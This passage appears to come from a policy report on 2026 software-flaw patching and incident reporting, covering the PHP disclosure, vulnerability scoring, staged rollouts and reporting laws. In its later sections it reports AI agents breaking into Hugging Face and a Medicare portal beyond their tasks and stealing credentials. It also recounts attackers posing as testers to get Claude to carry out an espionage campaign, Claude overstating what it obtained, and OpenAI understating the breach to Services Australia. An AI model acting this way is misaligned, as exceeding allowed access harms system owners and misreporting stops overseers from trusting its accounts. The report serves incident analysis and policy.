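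Whether it made sense to close a site depended on how much its owner could lose. Suppose a university would lose $20,000 by closing its website for a day and $2 million if attackers took over the server and stole student records. Closing would be worthwhile if the chance of a takeover that day were above 1%. The owner of a static site with no private data might lose the same amount by closing but only $50,000 in a takeover, so the chance would have to exceed 40%. The university could sensibly have closed its site on the morning of 21 October, when it had no patch and no reliable estimate of the risk, while the static site's owner could have waited.

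Urging operators to patch quickly was justified. Blanket advice to take sites down was harder to defend, particularly for operators whose firewall provider had already deployed a working defence. But few operators could tell that morning whether they had such protection, because the details they needed were still secret.

### What the PHP Foundation changed

The Foundation's reforms deal mainly with the failure of 2024. The security team is moving from consensus to majority decisions and encouraging compromise. The Foundation's leaders will step in sooner when a serious fix is stuck. These changes address the cause of the delay, but a majority can also choose badly, so the team will need to correct its mistakes quickly.

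Some of the rebuilding had begun before Calif's report. In May the Foundation created an Ecosystem Security Team to help with triage, coordination and making PHP harder to attack. It has since added AI tools to check reports and test environments that match every platform PHP supports, so its staff can confirm a claimed exploit sooner.

Funding remains the main doubt. The Foundation is asking companies, web hosts, cloud providers, distributions and governments to pay for the work, and Whittaker notes that bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. The Foundation can also choose which partners to trust with the next secret, but it cannot stop a distributor from publishing early or a researcher from posting a video that reveals it.

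| Stage | What worked | What failed | Whose decision | What the PHP Foundation did or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 warning | A developer noticed the fault during another repair | Work on a fix stalled for months | PHP's security team, by consensus | Majority decisions; earlier involvement of its leaders |
| August reports | Calif proved the danger, and the fix became the top priority | PHP needed outside proof before it acted decisively | The Foundation and the security team | More security staff; better tools for checking reports |
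| Secret preparation | Vendors and governments had weeks to get ready | The news reached someone who had not agreed to keep it | The maintainers, with OpenAI coordinating | Shared the patch with distributors in advance |
| Leak | The release came 23 hours later instead of 48 | watchTowr confirmed the rumour; Calif published a video by mistake | The forum user, watchTowr and Calif; the maintainers chose the new date | Moved the release up by a day |
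| Chainguard's images | Some users got the fix six hours early | Attackers could study the fix before most users had it | Dan Lorenc | Criticised the early release publicly |
| Official release | Four supported versions received fixes together | Older versions received no official release | The maintainers | Prepared source patches for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 |
| November update | The project fixed seven critical flaws | The October repair had left a gap | The maintainers | Released a further fix |

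## Getting patches onto live systems without breaking them

By the evening of 21 October 2026, anyone running a supported version of PHP could get the fix, but they still had to install it on machines in use. A patch can conflict with another program or stop a server from restarting, so operators weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of breaking something. In 2026 they had to do this for far more patches than before.

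### The operator's procedure

The table follows a hospital's staff as they deal with the flaw in the image library.

| Step | What the staff do |
|---|---|
| 1. Know what is running | Look up every server, program and device that contains the library, its version and who looks after it |
| 2. Rank the flaws | Put the public booking site, which accepts pictures from strangers, ahead of an internal archive |
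| 3. Apply a compensating control | Refuse picture files from outside until the patch is in |
| 4. Test | Install the patch on a copy of the system and open ordinary scans, very old files and very large ones |
| 5. Install in stages | Update one server, then a tenth of them, then the rest, pausing each time to look for errors |
| 6. Verify | Restart every program that uses the library, then search for leftover copies of the old version |
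| 7. Be ready to undo | Keep the old version and a fresh backup, and agree who may order a return to them |

The staff have to prepare for the seventh step before they begin the fifth. Going back to the old version also brings the flaw back, so the hospital should keep refusing outside pictures until it has a corrected patch. Some updates convert stored records to a format that the old version cannot read, and then the staff can go back only by restoring the records from the backup.

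A mistake in the first step can make all the others fail. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how the credit agency Equifax lost the records of about 148 million Americans. On 6 March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building web programs, announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax patched its systems within days but missed one old web application. Attackers began targeting that application on 13 May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. Years earlier, auditors had told the company to keep an accurate inventory and automate its patching.

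The scramble over PHP in October showed that many operators still lack such an inventory. Murphy and Stone think AI could help keep the inventory current by reading system logs and network traffic. AI could also rule out flaws in features that a system never uses.

### Which flaws to fix first

Three public tools help operators rank flaws, and each measures something different.

| Tool | What it gives | What it leaves out |
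|---|---|---|
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | A severity score from 0 to 10 | How likely an attack is |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, kept by CISA | A list of flaws that attackers have used | Attacks that CISA doesn't know about, and when the attacks began |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | A daily estimate of the chance that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | Whether this operator is exposed, and how much harm an attack would do |

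A CISA directive requires US federal civilian agencies to fix flaws listed in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) by set deadlines (*KEVGraph*, 2026). EPSS, which estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited, uses machine learning on many kinds of data, including exploit code and attacks on decoy servers (*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, 2026). It probably works less well for flaws in a hospital scanner than for those in a web server, because few people run decoy scanners.

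Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared CVSS and EPSS for an operator with time to examine only 5% of new flaws. They ranked 38,368 flaws published from March to December 2025 by their scores 30 days after publication. CISA added 40 of them to its catalogue over the next 180 days. The top 5% by EPSS included 16 of the 40, and the top 5% by CVSS included five. A random 5% would have included about two.

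Of the 11 flaws published in the first three months of 2026 that CISA later listed, four were in the top 5% by CVSS score and three were in the top 5% by EPSS score. These numbers are too small to say that either score was better. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were in neither top 5%.

CVSS did badly partly because so many flaws have the same score. In the 2025 group, the score alone determined only 241 of the 1,919 places. The researchers filled the rest with the earliest-published flaws among those tied at 9.8. When they applied this rule to early 2026, it left out every tied flaw published after 11 February, including one from March that attackers later used. If the number of CVEs doubles and the operator's time does not, the tied group roughly doubles too.

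Speed matters as much as the choice of score. By the 30th day, CISA had listed 92 of the 2025 flaws, more than twice as many as it added in the next 180 days. An operator who ranked new flaws once a month would have been late for most of them. Scores also change quickly. One flaw's EPSS estimate rose from 3.5% to 63.8% in the 23 days after its first week, while the severity score the researchers used fell from 9.9 to 8.8. CISA listed the flaw about two months later.

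The volume of CVEs has also overwhelmed one of the main sources of scores. NIST, the US standards agency, aimed to add details such as a severity score to every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database. SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes NIST's Harold Booth as saying, "Our ability to keep up is just not there." In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE.

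NIST now concentrates on the most dangerous flaws. It no longer routinely gives its own severity score if the organisation that assigned the CVE number has supplied one (The Hacker News, 2026). Operators therefore depend more on vendors' ratings of their own products, and vendors have some reason to play down flaws. But scores from outside NIST already help identify flaws that are later exploited. When Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded them, the number of such flaws caught using CVSS fell from five to one in 2025 and from four to none in early 2026.

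A sensible routine is to check CISA's catalogue daily and start with any listed flaw on a system exposed to the internet. Flaws with high EPSS estimates come next, and the rest can be ordered by severity. No public score includes what the hospital's own staff know, such as which server holds patient records. Staff can use that knowledge in Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which replaces the score with a series of questions. The answers lead to a decision, such as patching immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update.

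### Install now or test for five days

Suppose the hospital can either install a patch today without testing it or test it for five days first. All the figures here are illustrative. If the chance of a successful attack is 2% a day, the chance of a breach during the five-day wait is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. At 0.05% a day, it is 0.25%.

An untested patch has a 5% chance of causing an outage, which would cost a tenth as much as a breach. The expected cost of installing it immediately is therefore 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, of the cost of a breach. The table compares this with waiting, and with installing the patch on 5% of the servers first, then on the rest if nothing goes wrong within an hour.

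| Illustrative choice | Expected cost at 2% a day | Expected cost at 0.05% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Install everywhere now | 0.5% of a breach | 0.5% of a breach |
| Test for five days | 9.6% | 0.25% |
| Try on 5% of servers for an hour | 0.11% | 0.03% |

Of the first two choices, the hospital should install immediately at the higher attack rate and test first at the lower one. The two choices are equally good when the daily chance of attack is about 0.1%. If the outage would shut an emergency ward and do half as much harm as a breach, that break-even chance rises to about 0.5%.

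The one-hour trial is best in both columns because it exposes few servers to a bad patch and leaves the others unpatched only briefly. This result depends on every fault appearing within the hour. If half of the faults took longer to appear, the trial's figure would be about 0.35% at the higher rate of attack and 0.26% at the lower one. At the lower rate, five days of testing would do just as well.

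A compensating control can allow time for testing, but it has to be very effective. A filter that stops 90% of attacks cuts the daily chance of a breach from 2% to 0.2%, so the expected loss from waiting five days is about 1% of the loss from a breach. That is still twice the expected loss from installing immediately. The filter would have to stop about 95% of attacks for the two to be equal.

The daily chance of a break-in is hard to estimate. An EPSS estimate of 60% is the chance that somebody somewhere will be attacked through the flaw, not the chance that this hospital will be broken into. The chance also rises once a patch is out and attackers can study it, so the five days after a release may be much more dangerous than the five days before it. Only one of the flaws that Microsoft fixed in November was already under attack, but Childs (2026) warned in *The November 2026 Security Update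 Review* against reading this as a fall in attacks.

### The patch load of 2026

Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July update, a record at the time. It fixed nearly 1,000 in September and more than 1,400 in October, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). October's total exceeded the 1,261 fixed in all of 2020, Microsoft's previous record year. Microsoft fixed another 1,093 in November. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) put the monthly average a year earlier at around 100.

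These counts exaggerate the extra work. Microsoft combines many Windows fixes into one update, so a hospital does not install 1,093 separate patches. But bundling also prevents staff from installing one urgent fix and leaving the rest for later, and a larger update contains more changes to test. Ranking is therefore more useful for deciding which machines to update first than for deciding which fixes to install.

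Attackers end up using few of the flaws. Between January and mid-October 2026, CISA added 26 Microsoft flaws to its catalogue, while Microsoft fixed more than 4,000. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Krebs on Security that staff should patch those 26 first. That is good advice for a team that has fallen behind, but it doesn't protect against the next flaw that CISA adds.

Some of the patching work came from organisations' own scans. In the second quarter, Bank of America brought in about 1,000 contractors to join about 3,000 of its own technical staff in fixing flaws that models such as Mythos had found (Faridi, 2026, *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*). The Chinese trade publication CBINEWS (2026) reports that the chief executive, Brian Moynihan, feared the bank could not otherwise get through the findings quickly. He put the cost at more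 than $200 million, but that figure also covers work on money-laundering controls, and he did not break it down.

Moynihan expects the cost to fall as the bank clears its initial backlog. Other forecasts conflict. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) links to a November article in which Linus Torvalds sees signs that the surge of AI-prompted patches has peaked, but it also cites a report that Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, expects a "vulnerability tsunami" within a few months. Torvalds was presumably judging by Linux, and Microsoft's smaller November total is evidence from only one month.

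### What caused the November outages

Between 11 and 17 November, several large American organisations had serious outages. Many people blamed rushed security patches, but only one official explanation gives that cause. The table draws on *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

| Date | What failed | Public explanation | Officially attributed to security patching? |
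|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365 email and office tools | A failed server upgrade, and a hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer | No; Microsoft did not say what the fix was for |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration network; flights stopped for over four hours | A network malfunction | No |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug that affected internal hardware | No |
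| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update | No |
| 17 November | An internal National Security Agency (NSA) network for classified messages | Routine maintenance, according to the NSA | Yes, by the director of national intelligence |

The director, Jay Clayton, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. His account is consistent with the agency's own, since installing patches is a normal part of maintenance. If he is right, this was the kind of failure that restarting one server first can reveal.

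The wider theory depends on unnamed sources. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats a report by The Washington Sun that Stanciuc's publication had not verified. Three people familiar with private talks told the newspaper that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed the week's outages on hurried repairs of flaws found by AI. The fixes had supposedly overwhelmed their systems.

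The Trump administration said that nothing linked the outages. The theory could still be true, because several organisations could each have rushed a different patch. But it fits some cases poorly. Microsoft had been installing its faulty fix for months, and ordinary updates caused outages long before AI models found flaws. On present evidence, security patching probably caused the NSA's outage and may have contributed to others.

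### Systems that patches do not reach

Some systems will stay vulnerable even if their operators follow the procedure well. After the PHP release, Greig cited a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them showed end-of-life versions, and only 85,000 had been on the newest releases available before the emergency. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch.

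The number of vulnerable servers may differ from the number of addresses, because one address can serve hundreds of websites, and a distributor may have added the fix to an old version without changing its main version number. Still, 758,000 addresses is about 15% of the total, and many of their owners probably don't know that PHP's maintainers no longer support the version they run.

Support ends when the maker decides to stop paying for it, so the maker can change the date. Microsoft had planned to end free Windows 10 updates in October 2025, but after complaints it extended them by a year and then by another. Such extensions protect a lot of people quickly, but they also give owners a reason to put off replacing old machines.

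Industrial operators often struggle to find a time to install a patch. *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues) notes that operators of power, water and similar services run their equipment continuously, that much of it is old, and that they have few chances to test changes. A water utility might be able to stop a pump controller only once a year, and it still needs a patch from the equipment maker. After Heartbleed, a serious 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, some makers took weeks to rebuild their products, and others had gone out of business.

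Updating a medical device can endanger the patient. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved new software for about 465,000 pacemakers that a nearby attacker could have reprogrammed. Each patient had to visit a clinic for the update. The maker's earlier experience suggested that 0.003% of devices would stop working completely, or about 14 if every patient got the update. Nobody had reported an attack on a patient, so doctors and patients had good reason to discuss the update before going ahead.

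AI providers and security vendors can still reduce the danger where a patch cannot go.

| Help | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Filter rule for a firewall | Blocks traffic that looks like the attack | Attackers can vary the attack or come from a machine already inside the network |
| Detection signature | Alerts staff to the traces an attack leaves | Somebody has to be watching, and the attack may already have succeeded |
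| Fix adapted to an old version | Removes the flaw itself | Someone has to test it on the old system, and only the maker may be able to install it |
| List of the connections a device needs | Lets staff block every other connection | A connection missing from the list can interrupt treatment or production |

Security vendors are better placed to supply the first two, because their products already sit in front of customers' systems. An AI provider can give them access to a strong model to generate hundreds of variations of the attack and see which get past a draft rule. The model can also draft a fix for an old version or work out a device's normal connections from recorded traffic. All of this should happen on copies or recordings, because a probing request that a web server would ignore might stop an old pump controller.

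These measures need an end date. A filter rule protects an old scanner only while somebody maintains it, and new flaws in the scanner will need new rules. If replacement is two years away, the hospital should record the planned date and who will pay, and keep the scanner off the internet until then.

### Organisations with few security staff

Most operators cannot hire 1,000 contractors. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They describe organisations with old software, few security staff and slow patching as "trailing-edge".

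Murphy and Stone argue that such neglect has often been a reasonable gamble. Skilled attackers were scarce, so they chose rich targets and left most small firms alone. AI removes that protection by making each extra attack cheaper, and also gives firms less time to patch. A firm that waits for its first break-in before spending on security may find that specialists are all busy and that modernising its systems takes years.

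Part of their 2025 analysis is out of date. They thought that writing fixes was not holding back security, because vendors had fixed about 97% of Project Zero's findings within its deadline. That is no longer true for open-source projects, where many reported vulnerabilities are still unpatched. But small operators mostly fail to install patches that already exist, so the argument about them has become stronger.

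Newer research supports spending on other defences as well as faster patching. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) simulated attacks spreading through networks of connected systems. Resilience depended on faster repairs, but also on having fewer exposed systems and fewer connections between systems. A simulation can't show how much a real clinic would gain, but separating the booking website from patient records is cheap and doesn't require anyone to read vulnerability reports.

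*Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) points out that real workloads also arrive in bursts, and that some repairs take far longer than others. A clinic whose one technician can handle an average month will fall behind in a month like October. It would do better to arrange outside help in advance than to look for it when every other clinic is looking too.

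Murphy and Stone recommend five first steps: give one senior person authority over security, check vendors' security records before buying, measure how long patches take to install, use AI tools to review in-house code, and list all digital assets. Giving one person authority matters most in an emergency, when somebody has to be able to close the booking site without calling a meeting. A clinic that writes no software has little use for the code review.

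The smallest organisations usually do best by having less to patch. A dentist who rents an online booking service leaves the patching to its supplier, and automatic updates can patch the office computers. These updates will occasionally break something, but a dentist with no test system gains little from delaying them five days, except that other people may discover a bad patch first.

Murphy and Stone also want governments to subsidise security audits for small firms, and to let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence. Subsidies should help small firms more than the threat of lawsuits would, since a small firm may not know that it could be sued. But an audit alone doesn't ensure that patches get installed, as Equifax showed.

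### Patching systems that belong to someone else

If hundreds of thousands of owners leave a flaw unpatched, a government or company could in principle use it to enter their machines and repair them. The case for doing so is that an unpatched server endangers other people. Attackers use hijacked machines to send malware, hide their own location and overwhelm other sites with traffic. Some owners can't be reached, and others have forgotten the machine exists.

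The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both prohibit unauthorised access, and neither has a general exception for people who intend to help. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defines to include correcting a flaw. That policy does not bind other countries or stop a system's owner from suing.

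American courts have allowed some intervention. The clearest precedents come from Justice Department announcements.

| Year | What a court let the FBI do | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Delete hidden access tools that attackers had left on hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers | The flaws the attackers had used; the FBI installed no patches |
| 2024 | Remove malicious files from hundreds of routers that Russian military intelligence was using, and block remote management | The underlying weaknesses; owners could reverse the block |
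| 2025 | Make PlugX, a spying program, delete itself from about 4,258 American computers | The owners' other files and settings |

The 2021 operation relied on a rule, in effect since 2016, that lets one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more federal court districts. In all three cases attackers had already broken in, so investigators had evidence of a crime on the machines. A server that is merely out of date gives them no such basis for a search. The 2024 case comes closest to patching, because the FBI changed the routers' settings to keep attackers out, but the change was a reversible compensating control.

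The practical objection is that a stranger cannot follow the operator's procedure, because they don't know what else runs on the machine, cannot test on a copy of it and may have no way to undo a mistake. If someone patched a server at each of the 758,000 addresses and 5% of the patches failed, about 38,000 servers would go down with nobody ready to restart them. In 2003 the Welchia worm spread by itself, removed a harmful worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks too.

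Uninvited repairs would also make real attacks harder to recognise. Security staff who see someone using an exploit on their server cannot tell whether that person intends to repair it. A government with the power to enter any vulnerable machine might also search its contents, and foreign governments would treat the entry as an intrusion. OpenAI's idea of scanning the whole internet and repairing websites directly would face all of these problems unless the owners agreed first.

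Getting the owner's consent in advance avoids most of the problems with patching someone else's system. Operating systems already update themselves under terms the user has accepted, and a web host's contracts can allow it to make emergency repairs. Hosts are best placed to patch old PHP sites, because they can find the customer, take a backup and restore the site if the patch fails. Governments can also look for vulnerable machines without repairing them. Since 2019, a Japanese research agency has had legal authority to try easily guessed passwords on internet-connected devices, and internet providers then warn the owners.

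There is a reasonable case for going beyond that with a narrow emergency power, which would let a court allow a reversible block when attackers are already exploiting a flaw widely, the owner has not answered and the machine is endangering others. The order should forbid reading files, require notice to the owner and make the government pay for damage. It should exclude medical and industrial equipment, where even a blocked connection could hurt someone. Installing a full patch without permission is much harder to justify, because the owner has to deal with whatever it breaks.

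## Warning operators and authorities about attacks and incidents

An operator with an unpatched server needs to know quickly if someone is attacking it. If the attacker uses a commercial AI model, the AI provider can see what the account holder asked for, what the model wrote and often which commands it ran, but usually can't tell whether the attack worked. The operator can see unfamiliar logins, new files and data leaving the network, but can't tell that a model was involved or who the attacker will target next.

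If the attacker runs an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 on their own machines, no provider has logs of its use, so the operator has to deal with the attack without a provider's help.

### From a suspicious account to a warning

Suppose a provider's detection system flags an account for using a coding agent to try stolen passwords on a hospital's booking site. A person has to check the alert, because most such alerts are false. If 10 of 100,000 accounts belong to attackers, and the system catches 90% of attackers but also flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag nine attackers and about 100 innocent users. Many of the innocent users will be students and penetration testers, whose requests look much like an attacker's. Vetted access programmes help because the provider already knows who its testers are.

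The reviewer then works out who the target is. A web address may include the hospital's name, but an IP address may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers, and internal machine names often mean nothing to an outsider.

Closing an attacker's account cuts off their access to the model, but they still have the stolen passwords and can switch to another provider. The provider also can no longer observe the attack, so police may prefer to leave the account open for longer. If patient records could be leaving the network, however, the provider should close the account immediately.

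The provider can keep its warning to the hospital short. It should give the server's address, the times, and the commands and user accounts the attacker tried. It should also say that it doesn't know whether the attack succeeded, and include a phone number that someone answers at night. If a false warning costs the hospital $2,000 in staff time and a true one saves it $200,000 on average, a warning is worth sending when it has more than a 1% chance of being true. In practice the threshold has to be higher, because a hospital that gets 99 false warnings will probably ignore the next one.

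After that, the provider can share indicators of compromise, which are technical signs of an attack such as the attacker's network addresses and the hashes of malicious files. Other hospitals can search their logs for these signs without learning who was attacked first. The national cyber agency also needs the indicators because it can often reach victims that the provider cannot identify.

### What a provider may not know or share

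People tell AI models private things, and companies paste in confidential code, so a provider can't simply forward its logs. European data protection law recognises network security as a legitimate reason to use personal data, but only as far as strictly necessary. A provider warning a hospital about an attack should therefore share only the commands from the attacker's account that were aimed at the hospital's server. A notice to one victim should not name the others.

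Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no logs. Others use the model through a cloud company, which may be the only party that knows who they are.

Identifying the attacker is even harder, because the account may be stolen and its traffic may come through an anonymity network. But the hospital can block the attack without knowing whether a criminal or a foreign government is behind it, so uncertainty about the attacker is a poor reason to delay the warning.

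### Two cases, in 2025 and 2026

The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 is the best-known case of a provider warning victims. According to the company's report that November, it spent ten days mapping the activity, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. The attackers had told Claude they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, and had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign, and the attackers broke into a small number of their targets.

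Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret. A provider that believed its own model's account of the attack would have wrongly told some organisations that they had lost data, and only those organisations could check whether they had.

Several security researchers criticised the public report because it contained no indicators of compromise, so an organisation that Anthropic had missed could not use it to check its own systems for signs of intrusion. Anthropic may have shared such details privately, but that would help only the organisations that received them.

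In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed an attack by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. CyberScoop reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue. After a service failed on 4 July, OpenAI revoked credentials and told the software company JFrog about a flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the models then broke into Hugging Face and stole cloud credentials.

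iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed only well after the attack was contained and the FBI knew about it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's own 37-page account confirms that the company was unaware of the attack while it was happening. OpenAI had better evidence than anyone else, but nobody there had understood it in time.

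OpenAI made the attack public on 21 July, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore. Three days later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber agency, published a notice about it for businesses and government bodies. At that time, Australian officials did not know that another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

### The Medicare breach

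OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it found a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which the agency Services Australia runs. The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation.

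Emails and text messages released in parliament show who knew about the breach and when. The table follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), with times in Australian Eastern Standard Time, except for the last row.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after a review of past tests |
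| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an inbox that takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's security staff see the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The staff confirm that the vulnerability is real |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | News of the Prime Minister's public disclosure reaches Australia |

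The Prime Minister's office learned of the break-in about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to send an email. The government took the other nine days to inform the Prime Minister's office.

The 29 days are the hardest to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew which agency to tell. OpenAI is also partly to blame for the delay inside government, because its email described a "security vulnerability" and so looked like the kind of tip the inbox was set up to receive. A phone call to the Australian Signals Directorate would probably have reached senior officials much sooner.

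The email also understated what had happened. It said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI later listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. In both accounts, OpenAI found no evidence of access to patients' records. An error like this is a reason to label early findings as provisional and send corrections, but it doesn't justify waiting a month, since Services Australia could have begun checking its own logs on the first day.

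Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might have been compromised. According to OpenAI, those cases were less serious. Its agents queried a Victorian health reporting system with an exposed access key and received internal logs from a public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to bypass access controls, and appear to have obtained only public data.

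### What changed in Australia

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon promised the company would notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information, and then send regular updates. He also supported mandatory reporting. OpenAI is reviewing its tests back to November 2025 and has added monitoring and network restrictions.

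At the same hearing Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company would have notified the government within days or sooner. Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites, so it had not needed to do this in Australia. The government's review later referred to comparable incidents outside Australia at both companies.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led that review, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which found the timing and method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. It also criticised the government's own arrangements. Officials had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks but were unsure whether this incident was something new, so they were slow to consider its wider consequences. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) called it "a new kind of cyber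 incident". The cause was unusual, but Services Australia needed the same information as after any other break-in.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations from the AI review. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they neither create a reporting duty nor set a start date. Officials are to "consider" mandatory reports with deadlines. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and set up a regulator that can impose significant penalties. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the Medicare breach.

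Two of the recommendations are in tension. One is that officials should explore protecting companies that report incidents and near misses, similar to Australia's "limited use" rule, which restricts how the government can use what a company tells its cyber agencies. The other is that they should consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, favours criminal liability because AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them. But the threat of prosecution could make a company's lawyers slow down every warning. A workable compromise would bar prosecutors from using the warning as evidence but let them investigate the underlying conduct.

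### Who has to report what

Most reporting laws apply to whoever makes or runs the affected system, so they usually don't require an AI provider to report an attack it sees on someone else's system.

| Rule | Who must report | What they report | Deadline for the first report | Does it reach an AI provider whose model attacks someone else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Makers of software and connected devices | Flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents affecting the products' security | 24 hours | No; it covers flaws in the provider's own products, such as a desktop app |
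| EU NIS2 Directive | Medium-sized and large operators in sectors such as energy, health and transport | Significant incidents affecting their services | 24 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Yes, if the harm is serious enough |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Critical infrastructure operators | Substantial incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | No |
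| California's frontier AI law | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, in a few extreme cases |
| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Critical infrastructure operators | Incidents affecting their assets | 12 hours for the most serious, 72 for others | No |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. A maker must send a first notice, then more detail within 72 hours of learning of the problem, and a final report later. It must also inform affected users, which gives users such as hospitals some chance to protect themselves before a patch is ready. The Act doesn't cover volunteers who don't sell their software, and it places lighter duties on foundations that support open-source projects.

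The duty to report depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. Failed attempts, like some of those seen before the PHP release, would probably not be enough. An AI provider can supply this evidence, for example from logs that show an account breaking into a firewall through an unknown flaw. The provider may have no duty to report the break-in, but once it tells the firewall's maker, the maker has 24 hours to report it.

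The American law on critical infrastructure depends on a detailed rule from CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. The main protection for voluntary sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies, including AI providers, from lawsuits over sharing indicators of compromise if they first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Congress let the act lapse for six weeks in late 2025 and then revived it with temporary extensions, so a company has to check that it is in force before relying on it.

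The two laws aimed at AI developers would probably not have covered the Medicare breach even if it had happened in Europe or California. California's law concerns deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires grave harm. Mehta (2026) adds in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that tools built only for internal use are largely outside any formal regime, although they often include the most capable models. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in the rules on AI.

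The case for a legal duty to report incidents is strong, because voluntary disclosure has failed more than once. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters reported it, though employees said they had known for weeks. Reporting an incident embarrasses the company and mostly benefits others.

A 24-hour deadline is reasonable for a brief warning. The usual objection, that short deadlines produce inaccurate reports, is fair only when a full explanation is due in that time. A more serious problem is that the deadline normally starts when a company becomes aware of an incident. Under a 24-hour rule, Services Australia would have learned of the breach by 13 August, four weeks sooner than it did, but the rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found it. OpenAI discovered the breach because it chose to search its old tests,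 and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. Companies with a duty to report incidents should therefore also have a duty to monitor tests while they run.

### Can the sharing bodies act within hours?

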